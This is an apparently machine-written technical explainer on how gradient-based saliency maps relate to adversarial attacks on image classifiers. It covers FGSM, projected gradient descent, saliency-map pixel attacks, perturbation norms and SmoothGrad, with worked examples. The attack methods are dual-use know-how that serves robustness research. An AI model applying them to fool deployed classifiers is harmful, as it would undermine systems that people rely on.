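# Using gradient-based saliency maps to find adversarial weaknesses in image classifiers

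## Image classifiers, adversarial perturbations and saliency maps

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "gibbon". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which perform many steps of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training on labelled pictures sets the weights. Two papers on such networks appeared in December 2013. One reported adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image chosen to make the classifier give a wrong label. The other presented gradient-based saliency maps, images in which each pixel's brightness or colour shows its computed influence on an output.

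Adversarial perturbations and saliency maps both rely on calculating how fast a network's output changes as its input pixels change. *The Neural Echo* (Wang, Gaa and colleagues, 2026) still groups them as two uses of the network's first derivatives. A saliency map drawn to explain a classifier might therefore also show which pixels someone could change to make it misclassify an image.

### From pixels to a label

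The best-known example of an adversarial perturbation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, but changed its label to "gibbon" after the researchers added a pattern too faint for a person to see.

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255 in the usual 8-bit format (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) rescale these values to run from 0 to 1 and put them in one list, x. For a colour image h pixels high and w pixels wide, x has 3hw entries, or 150,528 at the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels.

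The network turns this list into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written zₖ for class k, and the label is the class with the largest. A function known as softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential in softmax makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. The "confidence" reported for a classifier in a paper is usually this probability.

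What decides between two particular labels is the margin, the predicted class's logit minus a rival class's logit. For the panda photograph and the rival "gibbon" it is

m(x) = z_panda(x) − z_gibbon(x)

and the label changes when the margin over some rival falls below zero. Softmax ties the margin to the probabilities, because p_panda / p_gibbon = exp(m). That makes it possible to work out roughly what the faint pattern did. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives GoogLeNet's confidence in "panda" as 57.7% on the original. No other class can have held more than the remaining 42.3%, so the margin over "gibbon" was at least 0.3. On the altered image "gibbon" had 99.3%, which leaves "panda" at most 0.7% and puts the margin at about −5 or lower. An invisible change moved the margin by more than 5. The pattern was no hidden picture of a gibbon, either: on its own it got the label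 "nematode", at 8.2%.

### The input gradient

Suppose someone raises the red value of one pixel by a tiny amount and leaves everything else alone. The panda logit moves a little, and the ratio of its movement to the pixel's movement, in the limit of ever smaller changes, is the derivative of the logit with respect to that value. The input gradient is the list of these derivatives for all n values in the image:

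∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂, …, ∂f/∂xₙ)

Here f is whichever output we choose to study. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that we don't have to change the pixels one at a time. Backpropagation computes the derivative of f with respect to every pixel using one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same procedure to differentiate with respect to the weights, but for an input gradient we hold the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the pixels.

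The choice of f matters more than it may seem. Saliency maps usually take the predicted class's logit, and recent work such as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) still defines the plain gradient map in this way. An attacker cares about the margin, whose gradient is the difference of two logit gradients:

∇m = ∇z_panda − ∇z_gibbon

If brightening a pixel on the panda's dark fur raises the panda and gibbon logits at the same rate, the pixel is bright on a map of the panda logit. But the gradient of the margin between the two logits is zero at that pixel, so a tiny change to it does not affect which logit is higher. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) came close to a margin map when they subtracted one class's map from another's in pictures with two objects. They did this in *SmoothGrad*, which proposed averaging the maps of many noisy copies of an image. But they rescaled each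 map before subtracting, so the result is not the gradient of the margin.

The third common choice is the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a classifier it is typically the cross-entropy, L = −log p_panda when "panda" is the correct label. Write mₖ for the panda logit minus the logit of class k. Differentiating then gives

∇L = −Σ pₖ ∇mₖ

where the sum runs over every class except "panda". So the loss gradient is a blend of all the margin gradients with the sign reversed, and each rival counts in proportion to its current probability. If "gibbon" is the only serious rival, the loss gradient and the panda–gibbon margin gradient point in almost exactly opposite directions, and it makes little difference which of them an attacker follows. Their sizes can differ enormously. At 99.99% confidence in "panda" the weights in the blend add up to 0.0001, so the loss gradient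 is nearly zero even where the margin gradients are large. A faint loss-gradient map is therefore weak evidence that a picture is hard to attack.

### Perturbations and their budgets

δ denotes the list of changes to the pixel values. An adversarial perturbation is a small δ for which x + δ is still a valid image but gets a wrong label. An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label beforehand, and untargeted if any wrong label counts as success. Networks other than GoogLeNet are also vulnerable. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues in its title that this is true of most networks in the most familiar family of image networks.

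"Small" needs a measure. The usual ones are norms, which Carlini and Wagner write in the general form (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 gives the sum of absolute changes, setting it to 2 gives the Euclidean length, and letting it grow without limit gives the largest single change. The three can disagree badly about which of two perturbations is the larger, as two simple changes to a 224 by 224 colour image show:

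| Norm | What it measures | Every value moves by 1/255 | One value moves from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute entry | 0.004 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 1.5 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute entries | 590 | 1 |

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation allowed in a stated norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, any number of pixel values may each change by up to ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007 for the panda image, which corresponds to the smallest step in the 8-bit encoding after GoogLeNet's rescaling. Carlini and Wagner warn that no norm matches human perception perfectly. A claim that a classifier resists attack is only well defined if the norm and ε are specified.

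### The two standard attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues built the panda's pattern with the fast gradient sign method. It computes the loss gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

δ = ε · sign(∇L(x))

The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a final clipping step that keeps the values inside the valid pixel range. The method is crude and takes little compute, but it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images from MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.25. This ε allows large changes to the image, but people can still read the digits.

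Projected gradient descent takes many small steps of this kind. After each step, it computes the gradient at the new image and, if the total change exceeds the budget, moves the image to the nearest allowed point. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses for a given image were similar. They took this as a sign that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better, but acknowledged that rare perturbations with much higher loss might exist. They also found adversarial perturbations that pointed partly against the loss gradient at the original image, which means this gradient alone does not reveal every direction in which an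 attack can succeed.

Adversarial training uses these attacks as a defence by training a classifier on perturbed images, so that small perturbations change its answers less often. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as two nested optimisations. The inner one finds the perturbation within the budget that maximises the loss, and the outer one finds the weights that minimise this worst-case loss. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained with the fast gradient sign method, the error rate on their perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Researchers usually measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget. In 2017, the best robust accuracy Mądry and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, was 46% against their strongest attack.

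### Where the two ideas came from

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used a general-purpose optimiser to approximate the smallest change, measured by ℓ2 norm, that would make a network give an image a chosen label. They altered a varied set of photographs that AlexNet, an ImageNet network of the time, had labelled correctly, so that it labelled them all "ostrich". On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the images hardly readable left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced it to zero. The altered digits often fooled other networks too, though the rate varied from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the one-step method and argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

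In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get spam past linear filters while keeping the message readable, and they object to histories that begin later. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) also developed gradient-based attacks independently in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013.

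Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced gradient saliency for deep image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They took the gradient of a class's logit, dropped the signs, and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. They preferred the logit to the probability because a class's probability can rise just because the other classes' scores fall. The earlier *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) had used the gradient of the class probability for the same purpose. Dropping the signs makes a map easier to look at, but an attacker needs them to know whether to brighten or darken a pixel.

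### Three questions for one map

Someone looking at a saliency map of the panda may want to know which pixels provide the evidence for "panda", which tiny changes would alter the score, or, given the altered photograph, which pixels the attack used to change the label to "gibbon". People easily confuse these questions, and the answers can differ.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use an example about money in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* to distinguish evidence from sensitivity. A model predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar adds almost ten times as much in the second. But the first investment contributes $105,000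 of the predicted total and the second only $10,000. Similarly, a pixel can contribute a lot to an image's current label even if changing that pixel slightly would barely affect the classifier's output.

A better saliency map will not always solve this problem. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that, in general, no saliency map of a piecewise-linear function can both faithfully reflect the function's local behaviour and account for its whole output. Many common networks are piecewise-linear functions.

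A saliency map of the original photograph is not enough to explain the attack, because it does not include the perturbation. A picture of the perturbation is not enough either, because the fast gradient sign method changes every value by the same amount, apart from clipping. The pixels that switched the classification from panda to gibbon therefore cannot be distinguished by the size of their changes from those that had almost no effect. Finding them requires weighting each change by its effect on the margin.

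Still, there is good reason to hope that one map could show all three. If a logit were a linear function of the image, a single list of weights would be enough to calculate them. The weight alone would give a pixel's sensitivity, the weight times the pixel's value would give its contribution, and the weight times the attacker's change would give the damage. A deep network is not linear, but Simonyan and colleagues approximate it with a linear function near a given photograph, and the weights of that function are the input gradient. They also expected the pixels that need the least change to affect the score most to lie on the object itself. Their results gave this some support, since they could use the maps to locate objects in photographs even though the network was trained only on image labels. If the expectation holds for the panda, a bright patch on its face marks the evidence for the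 label, the place where a small change does the most harm, and the place where the attack had its effect.

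## Why the input gradient shows where a small attack acts

An attacker only needs the linear approximation to hold over the short distance that the perturbation budget allows. If it does, the input gradient is enough to work out the best perturbation and its effect on the classifier's output.

### The most that a budget can buy

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the image x. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the loss by

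L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each pixel value contributes its gradient times its change to a sum the attacker wants to maximize. The best δ depends on the norm that limits it.

An ℓ∞ budget lets each input value change by up to ε, independently of the others. The attacker therefore changes each value by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, which is the fast gradient sign method. This raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, or ε‖g‖₁.

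Under an ℓ2 budget, a large change to one value leaves less room to change the others. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum to ε‖g‖₂, and the attacker reaches this limit by changing each value in proportion to its gradient. Under an ℓ1 budget, a unit of change to value i can add |gᵢ| to the sum, so the attacker should change only the value with the largest |gᵢ|. The sum is then ε times that |gᵢ|.

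Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the general rule: to first order, the worst loss increase within a budget ε is ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. This pairs ℓ∞ with ℓ1 and ℓ2 with itself. A formula for the best perturbation at any p from 2 upwards comes from Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*:

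δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

At p = 2, the exponent is 1 and the perturbation is proportional to the gradient. As p grows, the exponent shrinks towards 0, so the perturbation depends less on the size of each gradient component and, in the limit, only on its sign.

Random noise is much weaker than an attack because most of its contributions to the same sum cancel. If each value moves up or down by ε at random, the typical change in the loss is ε‖g‖₂ instead of ε‖g‖₁. For a 224 by 224 colour image whose gradient entries all have the same magnitude, the attack is about 388 (√150,528) times as effective as random noise of the same ℓ∞ size.

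### How far away the nearest wrong label is

A higher loss does not necessarily mean a different label, so an attacker has to look at the margin as well. By the same argument as before, a perturbation of size ε can lower the margin over class k by at most ε‖∇mₖ‖_q, to first order. Setting this equal to the margin gives an estimate of the distance to the nearest wrong label:

distance ≈ the smallest value, over all rivals k, of mₖ(x) / ‖∇mₖ(x)‖_q

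*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz et al., 2019) defines this quantity for the ℓ2 norm and calls it the linearised robustness.

In a two-pixel example, the correct class has a margin of 0.6 over its only rival, and the margin's gradient is (3, −4). An attacker can lower the margin by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second.

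| Budget | Smallest change that brings the margin to zero | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (−0.072, +0.096) | 0.6 / 5 = 0.12 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.086, +0.086) | 0.6 / 7 = 0.086 |
| one pixel only | (0, +0.15) | 0.6 / 4 = 0.15 |

The ℓ∞ distance of 0.086 means that no pixel has to change by more than 0.086. It does not mean that the ℓ∞ attack is the easiest, because the distances are in different units.

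The runner-up class is not always the nearest one. If this image had another class with a margin of 0.9 and a margin gradient of ℓ2 length 10, that class would be 0.09 away, closer than the runner-up at 0.12. Finding the nearest class takes the gradient of every class's logit, or 1,000 gradients per image on the usual version of ImageNet, and a saliency map of the predicted class's logit contains only one of them.

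Dividing the margin by the size of its gradient gives an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes the margin and its gradient ten times as large, so the raw gradient map becomes ten times as bright, but the labels and the estimated distance stay the same. Gradient size is therefore a poor basis for comparing two networks unless their margins are comparable.

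In many common networks the logits are piecewise linear, and Etmann and colleagues prove that the estimate is then exact if the linear piece around the image reaches the boundary, though they note that it typically doesn't. Even so, when they trained versions of ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, to different levels of robustness, the median estimate was fairly close to the distances that attacks found. But they trained these networks with a penalty on large gradients, which may also have made the linear approximation better than it would be for an ordinary classifier.

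The ratio becomes a guarantee if we replace the gradient norm at the image with the largest gradient norm anywhere within the budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues quote Hein and Andriushchenko's proof that no perturbation smaller than this new ratio can change the label. However, the largest gradient may occur at a point other than the image, and a saliency map shows the gradient only at the image.

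### Attacks on a few pixels

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so an attacker with an ℓ1 budget soon pushes the most effective value to its limit and has to move on to the next. A limit on the number of changed pixels leads to much the same strategy. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) turned this strategy into an attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. They extended the saliency maps that earlier researchers had used for visualisation, building a new kind of map from the derivatives of every class's output.

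One saliency-map attack starts from a target class t. For each pixel, it computes a, the derivative of the target's output with respect to that pixel, and b, the sum of the same derivatives for all the other classes. If a is negative or b is positive, the pixel scores zero. Otherwise it scores a·|b|, which is large when brightening the pixel sharply raises the target's output and lowers the total output of the other classes.

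Very few single pixels pass this test, so Papernot and colleagues score pairs. In their example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each fails alone, but together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9 and score about 27. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes all the derivatives and repeats until the label changes or it reaches a limit. On LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits, the attack produced the chosen wrong label 97.10% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784.

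This description doesn't specify whether the outputs are logits or probabilities. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports, following Carlini and Wagner, that the original attack used logits. The two-pixel example supports this. Probabilities always add up to 1, so their derivatives at any pixel must add up to zero, and 5 and 0.1 do not.

The survey also describes the attack as very slow. This is probably largely because it searches over pairs of input values. A digit image has about 307,000 pairs, and a 224 by 224 colour image has about 11 billion. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) describes a family of such attacks, which push a few pixels to their maximum or minimum.

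Changing a pixel from black to white is a large step, and a gradient computed at the original image may be badly wrong by the end of it. The map of the original digit identifies the first two pixels to change but may not identify the other thirty, which is a good reason to recompute the map after changing each pair of pixels.

### Why bright spots mislead

Looking for the brightest spots on a saliency map is the right approach for an attack that changes only a few pixels, but it can be a serious mistake for the ℓ∞ attacks that most robustness tests use.

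Suppose the gradient of a score is 0.01 at every value of a 224 by 224 colour image except one, where it is 50. An attacker may change each value by 1/255. Changing the value with gradient 50 moves the score by 50/255, or about 0.2, while changing the other 150,527 values together moves it by about 5.9.

Software usually rescales a map for display so that its largest entry becomes white. Here the faint values would have a brightness of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 255, which rounds to 0, or black. The viewer would see one white dot on a black background, even though 97% of the attack's effect would come from the background.

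Under an ℓ2 budget, the best attack for the same gradient puts almost all of its change into the dot. Mehouachi and Jabari show that the cosine of the angle between this attack and the best ℓ∞ attack is ‖g‖₁ / (‖g‖₂√n). In this example the cosine is 0.08, so the two attacks are nearly at right angles. Whether the dot marks the weak point of the image therefore depends on which changes the attacker may make.

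The quantity (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)², a version of the participation ratio from physics, measures how many values contribute meaningfully to a gradient g. It is 1 if only one value is nonzero and n if all n values have equal magnitude. For the white dot and its background, it is about 960.

The sum of the absolute values in the map, compared with the margin, determines ℓ∞ vulnerability, and rescaling the map for display discards this sum. Two networks with the same pattern of gradients produce the same picture even if one network's gradients are a hundred times as large. Keeping only the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, as Simonyan and colleagues did, can also lose up to two thirds of the sum. Anyone who uses a map as evidence about attacks should report both the ℓ1 norm of the margin gradient and the margin.

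### Gradient size and vulnerability in trained networks

All of this follows from algebra if the linear approximation is good enough. To test the approximation, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many small networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, using different methods and strengths. Some methods penalised the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient, and others trained on images perturbed by one-step attacks or projected gradient descent. They then attacked each network with projected gradient descent, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, and measured how often the label changed.

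Vulnerability rose with the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, along nearly the same curve for almost every training method. This attack recomputes the gradient as it goes, so its results did not have to match a prediction based only on the first gradient. Other attacks produced quite different levels of vulnerability, but the relation between vulnerability and gradient norm had the same shape.

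The experiment also supported a link between two defences, training on attacked images and penalising the gradient. In the first, the network trains on the average of its loss on the original image and its loss on the attacked one. To first order, the attack raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the gradient, so the average is the ordinary loss plus ε/2 times that norm. The two defences should therefore have the same effect when the perturbations are small, and in these networks they gave very similar results.

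The match was less complete on ImageNet. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a Swin Transformer, a type of image network, with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient and without any perturbed images. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy was 51.58%, against 56.12% for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. At 1/255, the gap between the penalty and adversarial training was 0.42 percentage points. We would expect a smaller gap at the smaller budget if the linear approximation gets worse with distance, but the gap may also have shrunk because the adversarially trained network was trained for the larger budget.

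The same penalty failed badly on a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Robust accuracy was 6.82%, and rose to 30.00% when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with a smooth alternative. Accuracy on unperturbed images also collapsed in the ReLU network, to 16.94%, so the training itself had gone wrong and the result does not show that large gradients are harmless in ReLU networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the sharp corner in the ReLU makes the penalty hard to minimise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did not have this problem with their much smaller ReLU networks.

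These experiments mostly compare whole networks, using gradient norms averaged over many images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also compared images within one network. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the average ℓ1 norm was 12 for images that withstood an attack and 87 for images that did not. Some of this difference may come from images the network misclassified before any attack, since such images had especially large gradients in the study's adversarially trained transformer. None of the results shows that the brightest pixels in a map are the ones an attack exploits.

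### Larger images have fainter maps and weaker defences

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also explain why the sum of the gradients tends to be large. Before training, a network's weights are random, and designers choose their spread so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. For a single neuron connected to d pixel values, this requires weights of typical size 1/√d. The effect of an ℓ∞ attack on the neuron is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of these d weights, so it grows like d/√d = √d. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they did not account for the weights getting smaller as d increases.

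The result carries over to deep networks. The derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel value is a sum over all the paths from that value to the logit. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its ReLUs are active, and nothing otherwise. A neuron with k inputs has weights with variance 2/k, and its ReLU is active about half the time, which gives a factor of 1/k. A wider network has more paths, but these factors exactly cancel the increase. The expected square of the derivative is therefore 1/d, however the layers are arranged.

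The proof applies only before training, assumes that each ReLU switches off independently of the weights, and does not cover the shortcut connections in ResNets. To see what happens after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks on each size. The average ℓ1 norm still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it, while ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Strong adversarial training weakened the effect and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

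If the √d rule holds, raising the image resolution makes the saliency map fainter and the classifier easier to fool. Going from 32 to 256 pixels a side multiplies the number of values by 64. The typical gradient at each value then becomes eight times smaller, and the damage from an ℓ∞ attack with the same ε becomes eight times larger.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, prove a stronger result about the gradient's direction, again for random weights. In a network with a single output, whose sign decides the label, a step along the gradient changes the sign with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows, while the step's ℓ2 length becomes negligible compared with the image's. The proof does not limit the network's width, as earlier ones did, and it requires the network to be nearly linear only along the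 gradient, not all around the image.

### Where the first-order prediction fails

The obvious weakness is curvature. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure it as the largest error that the linear prediction makes anywhere within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ|

where g·δ is the sum that we began with. The true change in the loss is never larger than the size of the predicted change plus γ, so a small γ means that we can trust the gradient.

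Qin and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 against projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and found that γ depended heavily on the number of attack steps used in training. It was around 0.1 with four or more steps and around 10 with one or two. A classifier that guesses at random among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, so an error of 10 makes the prediction useless.

The first-order formula often makes milder errors too. In the networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the gradient at the image was on average only half as large as the gradients around it, so the formula would predict about half of the damage an attack did. They also found that gradients shrank on the training images during training but grew on the test images, so maps of training images can make a network look safer than it is.

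An attack can affect the loss and accuracy differently. Late in training, the loss on test images rose while the error rate kept falling, and the relation between the attack's effects on loss and accuracy changed. This is another reason to prefer the margin, which is tied directly to the label.

The worst failures come from adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that takes little compute. This training can suddenly produce a network that resists the one-step attack and almost nothing else, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a case on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy against projected gradient descent fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass through the training data, while the network resisted the one-step attack throughout. Within 100 training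 batches, the cosine between the direction of the one-step attack and the direction that projected gradient descent found fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The gradient at the image no longer indicated where the successful attack lay, which is a case of gradient masking.

In a linear model, a longer step in the same direction always does at least as much harm as a shorter one. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this no longer holds after catastrophic overfitting. The researchers trained a network against attack steps of 8/255 and tested it with one-step attacks of other sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. They argue that the network had learned to keep its loss low only in the narrow regions that the training attack reached, and that the loss surface curved strongly between those regions.

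This also happens with larger images. Mehouachi and Jabari list a robust accuracy of 38.21% at a budget of 2/255 and 0.08% at 6/255 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with one-step attacks. In their own CIFAR-10 experiments, the participation ratio of the loss gradient dropped sharply as the collapse began, so fewer pixels accounted for most of the gradient. A saliency map made from such a gradient would have a few bright spots and might well look clearer than before, even though it no longer pointed towards the attacks that work.

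## How SmoothGrad averages gradients and what the averaging removes

The plain gradient map of an ordinary image network usually looks speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background, often right beside dark ones, for no reason visible in the photograph. SmoothGrad is a popular way to reduce this speckle. But if the speckle comes from real, rapid changes in the classifier's score, reducing it may also hide the sensitivity that an attacker exploits.

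### The method and the case for it

Smilkov and colleagues make n copies of an image x and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. They then compute the input gradient of the class's logit at each noisy copy and average the results:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εᵢ), with every entry of εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²)

SmoothGrad averages the signed gradients from n noisy copies of the image, so a gradient of 3 at a pixel in one copy cancels a gradient of −3 at the same pixel in another. Computing the map takes n backward passes instead of one.

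On Inception v3, an ImageNet network, noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave maps that looked clean but kept the structure of the photograph, though the best level varied by image. Using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference.

Smilkov and colleagues based their argument for averaging on how the gradient at one pixel changed under slight noise. They moved a photograph along a straight line towards a copy with noise of standard deviation 0.01, which a person can't distinguish from the original. The network classified every image along the line correctly, but the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixel's red, green and blue values varied widely, even compared with the largest entry in the whole gradient. They argued that a gradient this unstable is less meaningful than its average over nearby images.

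Whether the gradient variation that SmoothGrad averages out is less meaningful depends on what the map is for. Someone who wants to know why a network recognised a gazelle can reasonably ignore changes in the gradient between two indistinguishable images. But an attacker works at this scale, because an adversarial perturbation also produces an image that looks the same as the original.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye, since nobody knows what the correct map of a network should look like. They inspected 200 randomly chosen images and found the smoothed maps more coherent than plain gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. They left open whether the speckle reflects how the network classifies. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which smooths its own maps in the same way, still calls this uncertain. Looking at more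 maps cannot settle the question, because leaving out something true about the network can make a map look better.

### The exact gradient of a different function

Let f_σ(x) be the average of f(x + ε) over all possible noise. This is a smoothed version of the classifier's score. If we raise one pixel value of x by a small amount h, the same pixel rises by h in every noisy copy. The change in f_σ is therefore the average of the changes in f at the copies. Dividing by h and letting h shrink gives

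∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the identity holds if the gradient grows no faster than a polynomial. Piecewise-linear networks meet this condition because they have finitely many linear pieces, so their gradients are bounded.

As the number of samples grows, the signed map converges to the gradient of the noise-averaged classifier f_σ. Unless a defence deploys f_σ itself, an attacker targets the original classifier f, so the map is the gradient of a different function from the one under attack.

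The signed average has a practical advantage for studying attacks because it preserves subtraction. The SmoothGrad map of the margin between two logits equals one logit's map minus the other's, as long as both maps use the same noisy copies and neither is rescaled before the subtraction.

Taking the absolute value of each copy's gradient before averaging stops opposite signs from cancelling, so gradients of 3 and −3 average to 3 instead of zero. The result is also no longer the gradient of f_σ. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad with these absolute values, but the 2017 formula has none, so "SmoothGrad" results in two papers may come from different calculations.

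Smilkov and colleagues used absolute values only to display the finished average. They found this gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, perhaps because the same object can be lighter than its background in one photograph and darker in another. They also capped each map at its 99th percentile, which keeps a few extreme entries from making the rest look black but changes their relative sizes. Calculations about attacks should therefore use the uncapped map.

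### A one-pixel example

Let x be the change in a single pixel value, so that x = 0 is the original image, and suppose the score changes by

f(x) = x + 0.05 sin(100x)

The score x + 0.05 sin(100x) has a steady slope of 1 plus a ripple that repeats every 0.063 and never moves the score by more than 0.05. Its gradient is 1 + 5 cos(100x), which equals 6 at the original image, where x = 0.

Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the amplitude of a ripple of this kind by exp(−100²σ²/2). At σ = 0.05 the factor is exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004, so the smoothed function is almost exactly the line f_σ(x) = x, whose gradient is 1.

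A step of 0.01 raises the score by 0.052. The raw gradient predicts a rise of 0.060, while the smoothed gradient predicts 0.010, about a fifth of the true effect. At some points the smoothed gradient has the wrong sign. At x = 0.0314, for example, the raw gradient is −4 and increasing x by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.032, but the smoothed gradient still predicts a rise of 0.010.

The comparison changes for longer steps. Suppose the score is a margin, so that the attacker lowers x until the margin reaches zero. Dividing the margin by the gradient, as before, gives an estimate of how far the attacker has to go:

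| Margin at the original image | Estimate from raw gradient | Estimate from smoothed gradient | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.0052 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Which map is better depends on the height of the ripple relative to the margin, and a single map doesn't show that height. When the margin is small, the ripple alone is enough to change the label, and the smoothed gradient makes the image look almost six times as safe as it is. The ripple hardly matters when the margin is large, so the raw gradient makes the image look less safe than it is.

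The comparison between noise and attack is less obvious in a real image, which has many more pixels. Noise with σ = 0.1 at each of 150,528 pixel values moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 39, while an ℓ∞ attack that changes every value by 8/255 moves it only 12. But the noise is spread over every direction, so it typically moves the image by just 0.1 along any particular one, whereas the attack moves it the full 12 along a single direction.

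So noise at this level cancels ripples that repeat within about 0.3 along their own direction. An attack of length 12 in that direction would cross about 40 of them, but the attacker gains at most the height of one ripple, however many the attack crosses. Smoothing is most likely to hide a weakness that a tiny change, or a change to a few pixels, could exploit. It should do less to hide the steady slopes along which a whole-image attack builds up its effect. This reasoning considers one ripple at a time, though, and a network's score may contain many ripples running in different directions, with an attack able to gain a little from each.

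### Squaring before averaging

Squaring the gradients at each noisy copy before averaging stops positive and negative values from cancelling. In the example, the mean of (1 + 5 cos(100ε))² is 1 + 25/2, or 13.5, because the squared cosine averages one half. The ripple accounts for 12.5 of this, although it contributes almost nothing to the signed average.

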